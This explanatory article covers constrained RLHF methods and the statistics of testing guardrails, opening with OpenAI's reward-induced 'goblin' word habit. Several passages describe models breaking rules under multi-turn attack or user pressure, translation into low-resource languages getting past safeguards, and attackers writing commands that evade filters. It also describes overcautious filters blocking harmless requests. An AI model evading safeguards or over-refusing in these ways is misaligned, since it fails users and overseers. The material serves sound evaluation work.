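OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and removing its prompt reduced GPT-5.4 Thinking's use of creature words. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late to stop it learning the habit. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

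Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, an outside site where users compare anonymous models, confirmed that GPT-5.5 produced more outputs with words such as "gremlin" and "troll". LMArena had no instruction to suppress these words.

For Codex, OpenAI fell back on an instruction in the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the rule, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins and several other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins, Gremlins'* reports that the rule appears twice in base instructions of more than 3,500 words.

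The instruction has to outweigh both the trained habit and the effect of naming the creatures. The exception allows for a programmer writing a game about goblins. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who want the creatures kept.

The training repairs should work better because they act on the suspected cause. A word-based data filter can still delete legitimate text, as it would if OpenAI's list included "frog". OpenAI's report ends with GPT-5.5 and has no measurements of models trained after the repairs, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

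### Turning a limit into a penalty

OpenAI discovered the goblins after the reward had already favoured them. A developer who knows in advance what to avoid can score it separately. Dai and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Safe RLHF, in 2023. People compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. The reward model learns from the helpfulness judgments, and a *cost model* from the harm judgments. Developers then train the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost c at or below a limit, τ.

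To enforce the limit, the training program uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable penalty λ that is never negative. The program trains the model on the combined score

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. If the model would meet the limit anyway, λ can fall to zero. For any fixed λ, the ideal solution is the same reweighting as before, with the combined score in place of the reward:

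π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)

With λ = 2 and β = 0.5, one extra point of cost divides an answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55. The limit is therefore a hard objective for the average cost, but it puts only soft pressure on each answer.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training but doesn't guarantee that even the finished model's average cost will meet the limit.

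### What an average can hide

Suppose 99% of a model's responses have a cost of −1, and 1% have a cost of +50. The average is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in a hundred is terrible.

Negative costs make this possible, because very harmless answers offset harmful ones. If each harmless response has a cost of −1, almost 2% of responses can have a cost of +50 without exceeding the limit. If training lowers the cost of each harmless response to −2, that share rises to almost 4%. A model could therefore meet the limit by making its safe answers even safer, without changing how it answers a request for a poison.

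The average cost also depends on what people ask. If dangerous requests become more common, so that 3% of responses have a cost of +50, the average rises to +0.53 and the same model violates the limit.

A stricter objective would apply the limit to each response. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write this as a cost c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the model can give. They explain that enforcing the limit on every possible response is hard with neural networks, so, like most researchers in this area, they limit the average cost instead.

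A model that ends in an ordinary softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it can't meet the stricter limit if any of those texts has a positive cost. Counting negative costs as zero would stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones and raise the average in the first example to +0.5, but training still couldn't bring that average to exactly zero. A per-response limit therefore needs a mask or an output check.

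### Testing the average on new prompts

HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds a final exam to Safe RLHF. The developer sets aside some prompts before training. The trained model answers them, the cost model scores the m answers, and the program calculates a cautious estimate of the average:

U = mean + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the developer accepts an error probability δ of 10%, t is about 1.3. The program releases the model only if U is at or below the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can go back to the original model.

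By the theorem, the whole procedure returns a model that violates the limit with probability at most δ. The 10% limits the chance of releasing a model whose average cost is too high, not the share of harmful answers. In the earlier example, with an average of −0.49 and a standard deviation of about 5.1, a typical sample of 100 answers would give U = +0.17, and the model would fail. With 1,000 answers, U would be about −0.28, and the model would pass even though it still gives terrible responses. The test protects the developer from a lucky sample, but more test data only gives stronger evidence that the average is low.

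The training stage is stricter than the exam. To make a pass more likely, the program trains the model to keep its mean cost plus K standard deviations under the limit, with

K = 4t / √B + 2t / √n

where B is the number of responses in a training batch and n the number of test prompts. With B = 64 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.69. The example model would then have a padded cost of about +3, far over the limit, because its rare severe responses make the standard deviation so large. This could reduce such responses during training, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

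The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption when failures are rare and severe. If the 1% of bad responses have a cost of +150 instead of +50, the true average is +0.51 and the model should fail. But a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. Every response in such a sample has a cost of −1, so the standard deviation is zero and the model passes. This happens far more often than the guaranteed maximum of 10%. With 1,000 responses, the model would pass only about 3% of the time.

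Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative to the t-test that requires only a known range of costs. Certifying the original example, with costs of −1 and +50, would typically take about 12,500 answers with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with about 180 with the t-test.

The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers and changes in users' habits can make this assumption false.

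To test the guarantee, they mainly relied on an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times with δ = 10%. None of the 30 models violated the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, a run of 30 without a violation would occur about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theorem. But every candidate passed the check, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would reject a model that violates the limit.

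They also trained one Llama 3.2 3B model with each method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. A single run at each limit is weak evidence about how often either method fails. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. It judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

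HC-RLHF's own cost model classed 97% to 99% of the method's answers as safe across three trained models and two groups of answers. It classed the other 1% to 3% as unsafe, which the method allows because it limits only the average cost across answers.

### Where harm begins on the cost scale

All these calculations assume the cost model's scores are correct. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on Bradley–Terry comparisons, which depend on the difference between the costs of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would leave those differences unchanged, so the cost model would fit the data just as well. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody checks which scores go with harmful answers.

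Safe RLHF deals with this by also training its cost model to score answers labelled harmful above zero and those labelled harmless below zero. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, since five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs. In their example, all ten comparisons rank one safe answer as more harmful than a very safe one. The best compromise then gives the first answer a cost of about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

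This example exaggerates the problem. In a real set of five answers, the slightly less safe one would also be compared with worse ones, which would bring its cost back down. An error in this direction is still plausible, because when two harmless answers are compared, one has to be ranked as more harmful.

Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words instead of meaning. It classed one answer as unsafe even though the answer refused to help with "social engineering" on the grounds that the practice is dangerous and unethical. Their own method, CS-RLHF, uses a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. Any information that could help someone do harm is labelled unsafe, whatever the user's intention.

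They then had human experts check 1,000 answers written by each of the two trained models:

| Answers written by | Cost model | Answers it called safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |

The two cost models were about equally reliable when they labelled an answer safe, but they differed in how many safe answers they identified. The experts confirmed at least 714 safe answers from Safe RLHF, so its own cost model identified at most 12% of them. A model trained against such a cost model loses reward for many acceptable answers. Pandit and colleagues designed the dataset and the new classifier themselves, but the result also held on XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that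 sound dangerous. On CS-RLHF's answers to XSTest, the new classifier scored 0.96 and the old one 0.32.

### Replacing the adjustable penalty with a fixed one

CS-RLHF also changes the way training enforces the limit, d. It maximises

average of r − λ · max(0, average of c − d)

The penalty coefficient λ is fixed and applies only while the average cost is over the limit. By the theorem, if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward, the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε. A larger excess would bring a penalty larger than any possible reward, so a model within the limit would do better.

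The argument assumes that rewards are never negative. If they run from −R to R, a model within the limit could score as low as −R, so λ has to be at least 2R/ε. The theorem also assumes that some model meets the limit and that training finds the best solution, which nobody can verify for a large network.

With rewards from 0 to 10, keeping the excess below 0.1 would require a penalty of 100. Pandit and colleagues don't calculate R in practice. They choose a moderate λ by trying several values, so the theorem doesn't certify the model they train. They also state that their objective limits the average cost, not the cost of each response.

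The measured results are better than the proof alone would suggest. When both models answered 120 new jailbreak prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model classed 14 of CS-RLHF's answers and 98 of Safe RLHF's as unsafe. This test favours CS-RLHF, because its model was trained to score well on the same cost model. Human judges compared answers to 1,172 prompts and saw a smaller difference. They preferred CS-RLHF in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half.

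It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the fixed penalty. CS-RLHF replaced the cost model and the penalty at the same time, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work. One of their experiments changes only the penalty. When λ varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the jailbreak answers that had been unsafe fell below the threshold. When λ was fixed at 30, all answers did, but many became much less helpful. Because 30 is three times the largest varying value, the experiment doesn't show whether the difference came from fixing the penalty or from making it larger.

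### Applying a limit without retraining

LARA, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer samples 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scores them for reward and cost. A program then searches for the penalty λ that brings the average cost to the limit. In the ideal reweighting, the average cost never rises as λ grows, so the program can try a value, check whether the average is too high or too low, and halve the range each time.

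In use, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc, a method called *best-of-N* sampling. The proof that the right λ makes the average cost meet the limit applies to the ideal reweighting, which best-of-N only approximates. It assumes, among other things, that some model can keep its average cost strictly below the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also use λ in choosing each token, but they describe that version as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

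Their second theorem bounds the error from estimating λ on a sample, but the bound is too loose to be useful. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.5 and λ can be at most 2, then with 20 answers per prompt the bound is over a billion, even though the actual error can't exceed 2.

The measurements are more informative. For Llama 3.2 3B with best-of-20, the search gave these results:

| Limit on average cost | Penalty λ | Average cost reached |
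|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The model met a limit of −3 without any penalty. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 made the penalty about ten times as large and lowered the average cost by only 0.14. At −5, no penalty was large enough, because no selection from the original model's answers has an average cost that low.

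The limits also show that the cost scale is arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen 2.5 3B because the two models started from very different average costs. A developer can't tell from either number how many harmful answers remain.

When separate reward and cost models scored answers to 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with the calibrated penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. Safe RLHF, which does change them, did better. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, best-of-N performed almost the same with no penalty, the calibrated penalty of 0.6 or a penalty of 2.

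Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Across methods and penalties, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models, which suggests that both of its ratings reflected general quality. This is reasonable, but the cost model may also have improved in ways that don't matter to an outside reader. Human ratings would help decide between the two explanations.

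### When a limit adds something to a penalty

The four methods promise different things:

| Method | What the proof covers | What it assumes besides a correct cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Nothing about the finished model | – |
| HC-RLHF | Training returns a model with too high an average cost with probability at most δ | Normal sample mean, unchanged prompts |
| CS-RLHF | The average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε | Training finds the best solution, λ is large enough |
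| LARA | The right λ makes the average cost meet the limit | Ideal reweighting, attainable limit |

If the limit applies to the average cost, the ideal result is the same as that of some penalty. A developer who set λ = 0.605 would get the same answers from Llama as one who set a limit of −4 and let LARA find the penalty. Setting a limit helps the developer choose λ, recalculate it when the model or the prompts change, and learn that a goal such as −5 is out of reach. A developer could also do this by trying several penalties and measuring the average cost of each, but that takes more work.

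Unlike a penalty, HC-RLHF's test can stop a release. A penalty influences training, but the developer ends up with a model whether or not the penalty worked. The test doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so it could also be used after training with a fixed penalty.

The difference is greatest when a single bad answer matters. Suppose a penalty divides the odds of a harmful answer by e⁵, about 148. On an ordinary prompt where 1% of answers were harmful, the share falls to less than 0.01%. On a prompt where 99% were harmful, it falls only to 40%. If such prompts are rare, the average share of harmful answers stays low, but a user who sends one still has a 40% chance of getting a harmful answer.

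A limit on each finished answer can prevent this. Pandit and colleagues apply one in a version of best-of-N that subtracts from each candidate's score λ times the amount by which its own cost exceeds d. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. With ten candidates, they report more than 90% safe answers, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The guarantee doesn't apply if none of the ten is within the limit, which happens about 11% of the time when only a fifth of a model's answers to a prompt are within it.

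With rejection sampling, the developer doesn't need the penalty, because a program can return the most helpful candidate within the limit, or refuse if there is none, so no released answer exceeds the limit. But the cost model can still be wrong. The experts judged 56 of the 898 CS-RLHF answers that the new cost model classified as safe to be unsafe, so a filter that perfectly enforced its classifications would still have released about 6% unsafe answers.

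## Measuring failure rates and combining methods

Developers can only learn how often a steering method fails on their own prompts by measuring it. The measurement also shows whether one method is enough.

### Setting up the test

The developer first runs the model without the method and records how often the unwanted behaviour occurs. A clean result means little without this figure. If the untreated model misbehaves in 1% of answers, there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 answers even if the method does nothing. The developer then runs the same prompts with the method on and counts leaks, legitimate answers that the method blocked or spoiled, and side effects such as a loss of fluency.

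A method should be tested on prompts that nobody used to tune it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 pattern rules that check commands before an AI agent runs them. The rules' makers had tuned them on one set of test cases, adding a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The rules missed 6.1% of the commands they should have blocked in that set and 52.9% in an outside set. The outside set covered cloud services, which the rules don't target, so tuning explains only part of the difference.

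A sample of real requests shows how often users will encounter a failure, and public test sets are a poor substitute. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public test sets with 9,089 real queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

But real requests may include few that strongly invite the behaviour. In Rana's experiment, violations rose from 5% to 44% as semantic pressure increased, so the developer should add inviting prompts and report their results separately. If inviting prompts make up 1% of traffic and cause violations 20% of the time, while other prompts do so 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar idea for very rare errors in mathematics problems. It samples more heavily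 where failures concentrate and corrects for this afterwards, so it needs fewer runs.

A method can also work for one answer and fail later in the conversation. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models on behaviour rules that organisations might set for their own assistants. GPT-4o broke 0.2% of the rules in single exchanges, but 25.1% when an automated attacker spent several turns trying to make it break them. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the figures were 1.8% and 84.4%. Under attack, a rule counted as broken if any of the attacker's five strategies worked. Without the attacker, five of the six models did no worse in longer conversations than in single exchanges.

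Other tests found more failures even without such an attacker. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used prompts that tend to provoke violations. Of the conversations in which the first answer met the requirement, 45.9% contained a violation within the next three exchanges. Asking a model to repeat its rules can't replace such a test, because a model can recall rules that it breaks. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite could still recall its constraints but violated them in 42.1% of 38 runs after one turn of user pressure and in 86.8% after five.

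Results in English may not hold in other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Filters also weaken, and in *SingGuard* (2026) the F1 score of one Qwen3Guard classifier fell from 0.84 on one multilingual test to 0.52 on a harder one. Several classifiers flagged too little outside English, so their accuracy stayed high while their recall fell sharply. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) therefore recommends setting thresholds and reporting results separately for each language.

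To measure overblocking, a developer needs harmless prompts that look suspicious. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The false-alarm rate of one classifier, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on these prompts, but in *Safety-Flag* (2026) it missed 50.2% of harmful items, a weakness that testing only on harmless prompts would not have revealed.

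### How many trials a test needs

If a share p of answers leak, the chance that n independent answers contain no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, not zero. Kaur calculates that lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and that the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test set, can lower it only to 0.57%. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

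Comparing the failure rates of two methods takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one method's rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change halves a 1% leak rate.

The size of the test also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a developer who initially thinks a system is equally likely to have a leak rate of 1% or 0.5%, and for whom releasing it at the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as delaying it needlessly. That developer should release the system only after 915 trials without a leak. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the number rises to 9,204.

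A reported rate is hard to use without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a published 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

These calculations assume that the results are independent. Repeated answers to the same prompt violate that assumption, because a prompt that makes the behaviour likely in one answer makes it likely in all of them.

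Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to each of 20 prompts and finds no leak among the 320 answers. If the answers are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.9%. But if each prompt either always leaks or never does, repeated answers to the same prompt add no information, so the developer has only 20 trials and the bound is 14%.

Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. The *design effect* estimates how much repetition reduces the information in a sample:

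D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. Dividing the total number of answers by D gives the approximate number of independent answers.

Rana dealt with the problem by resampling whole prompts, a form of the *bootstrap*. A program draws prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It then takes all 16 answers to each drawn prompt and calculates the violation rate. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the confidence interval.

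Rana's group with the highest semantic pressure contained 903 prompts and 14,448 answers, and 43.9% of the answers were violations. Resampling by prompt gives an uncertainty of about ±2.7 percentage points. Treating the answers as independent, as the first version of Rana's paper mistakenly did, gives ±0.8. The 14,448 answers therefore provided about as much information as 1,300 independent ones, a design effect of about 11.

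Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do this resampling. It doesn't help when a test finds no failures, though, because every resample also has none and the interval has zero width. The developer then has to use the exact bound and count each prompt once.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that paraphrases and translations of a prompt belong in the same group as the original. According to Kaur, an attacker's campaign also counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because each message builds on the replies to earlier ones.

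It isn't always clear what a published failure rate measures. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic drew five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

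### Checking the judge

A developer can use string matching, a language model judge or human reviewers to decide which answers are leaks. String matching takes little compute and a language model takes more. People are slow, but their labels are usually the standard. To compare the three methods, the developer has people label a sample of answers and runs the other two methods on the same sample.

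Let s be a judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate. If the true leak rate is θ, the judge flags a share sθ + f(1 − θ) of all answers. The true rate is therefore

θ = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. It can change an estimate considerably. Khan and colleagues' list of refusal phrases flagged 29.4% of their sample, with s = 57.5% and f = 1.25%. The formula gives 50%, the true share of refusals. The two figures necessarily match here because both error rates come from the same sample.

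The raw figure can also be too high. If a judge catches 90% of leaks, wrongly flags 5% of clean answers and flags 8% of all answers, the corrected leak rate is 3.5%. For this judge, the raw figure is too high whenever the true leak rate is below one third, because false alarms then outnumber missed leaks. It is accurate at one third and too low above that.

The confidence interval has to account for the uncertainty in s and f. For one judge with fairly high error rates, Lee and colleagues found that an interval narrower than ten percentage points required about 200 human-labelled answers, however many answers the judge scored.

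The correction helps little when leaks are very rare. Suppose a judge flags 0.6% of answers, and in the check it wrongly flagged 1 of 200 clean ones. Its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%, so false alarms might explain all of the 0.6%. Having people read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others is better.

The judge's error rates may also differ between methods. A model under a ban may use euphemisms that the judge misses. A correction based on the untreated model's answers would then make the ban look more successful than it is. The developer should therefore label a sample for each method and each language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in six of seven languages with little training data, translating the text and running an ordinary classifier detected toxicity better than a language-model judge did.

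### Filters that miss the same cases

A developer can run several filters in sequence so that each catches violations the others miss. Two filters that each miss 5% of violations together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent (0.05 × 0.05), but 5% if they miss the same cases. The separate miss rates aren't enough to calculate the combined rate, so the developer has to run both filters on the same known violations and count the ones that get past both.

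Yang tested pattern rules and language-model judges on 560 commands that an agent should not be allowed to run. The pattern rules missed 13.4% of them and one language-model judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, whereas independence would predict 1.1%.

Only seven commands got past both methods in the first pair, and Yang does not claim that the methods' errors are independent. Nobody was trying to evade the filters, but an attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them, leaving the judge as the only defence.

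Improving one filter doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the miss rate of the rules alone by a fifth. But combining the larger rule set with three judges still missed exactly the same commands as before, because the judges already caught all the additional commands that the new rules caught.

If a filter can refer doubtful cases to a person, its miss rate depends on whether a referral counts as a catch. One judge in the study missed 1.4% of the commands if referrals counted and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is appropriate only if somebody reads each referral before the command runs.

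Language models from different companies share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among ten judges built from smaller open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, so by the design-effect formula the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

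Adding weaker judges makes a panel more varied but may improve its verdicts only slightly. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, while the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better on their own, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, which was harder for all the judges, the mixed group did best, at 71.3% compared with 67.3% for the six leading models.

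Even unanimous judges can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be debatable, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as correct.

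False alarms add up when any one filter can block an answer. Two filters that each block 1% of legitimate answers together block 1.99% if their false alarms are independent, and between 1% and 2% otherwise. Each extra filter therefore needs to catch enough new leaks to justify the false alarms it adds.

### An invented example: a competitor's product

Suppose the shop sells fans, and a competitor's best-known fan is called the Breeze. The shop's assistant must not name that fan, but it may say that a fan gives a pleasant breeze. The figures in this example are invented.

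The shop collects 10,000 customers' questions, draws one answer to each and has people check the results. Without any method, the assistant names the competitor's fan in 400 answers. The shop then tries three methods on the same questions:

- The instruction tells the assistant not to mention the Breeze.
- The word list discards any answer containing the word "breeze" and has the assistant write another. After three failed attempts, the customer gets a prepared reply.
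- The classifier has learned to tell the fan from the wind. The program replaces the answers it flags in the same way.

The shop estimates that each spoiled legitimate answer costs it €0.10 in annoyed customers. The last three columns add this to the running cost and the cost of the leaks, for three possible costs per leak:

| Method | Leaks | Legitimate answers spoiled | Running cost | Total at €0.05 per leak | Total at €0.50 | Total at €100 |
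|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | €0 | €20.00 | €200 | €40,000 |
| Instruction | 60 | 20 | €1 | €6.00 | €33 | €6,003 |
| Classifier | 30 | 50 | €5 | €11.50 | €25 | €3,010 |
| Word list | 10 | 300 | €2 | €32.50 | €37 | €1,032 |

The instruction fails mainly when customers press for a comparison. The word list misses only misspellings and translations of the name, but it forces the assistant to rewrite 300 harmless answers about moving air. It discards about 690 drafts in total, so the assistant writes roughly 7% more text. The classifier lets most of the harmless answers through but misses more leaks than the word list does.

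The instruction is the cheapest choice if a leak costs less than about €0.23. Above that the classifier is cheapest, until €1.10, when the word list becomes cheapest. The word list's ten leaks are a small count, but the 95% interval, from about 5 to 18, is still below the classifier's, from about 20 to 43.

Now suppose that, under a settlement, the shop must pay €100 each time the assistant names the fan. Even the word list would then cost about €1,000 per 10,000 answers, so the shop considers using all three methods together. This would spoil up to 370 answers, but at €0.10 each they would cost at most €37.

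The instruction lets through 15% of the original 400 leaks, the classifier 7.5% and the word list 2.5%. If their failures are independent, using all three leaves about 0.11 leaks per 10,000 answers, costing €11. If the other two methods also fail on the ten answers that the word list misses, all ten leaks remain and cost €1,000.

The shop can learn how much the methods' failures overlap only by testing the methods together. If 10,000 new questions produce no leak, the upper bound is 3 leaks per 10,000 answers, or €300. That rules out complete overlap, but confirming the €11 expected if the failures are independent would take about 270,000 answers without a leak.

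### When to test again

A new model version can reverse which type of error a filter makes more often. On Yang's commands, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised only 4 false alarms. A company that switched to the newer version without testing it would have replaced an overcautious filter with a lax one.

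The judge's instructions may matter as much as its version. In an older run with somewhat different instructions, a model recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 commands and raised 6 false alarms. A developer should therefore repeat the test after changing a prompt, word list or threshold, and before offering the assistant in a new language.

The model that answers a request can also change without the developer doing anything. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that answered. Developers who record this field with every answer can notice a switch and repeat the test.

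Users' requests also change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used additional classifiers to detect such shifts. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 shifts and the best pair detected 48. Adding a third classifier did not improve detection.

If a leak turns up in use, the developer can add the prompt to those used to tune the method, but the next test then needs fresh prompts, and enough of them. A quick check of 50 prompts after each update will reveal a collapse, but finding no leaks in it only supports the conclusion that the leak rate is below about 6%.
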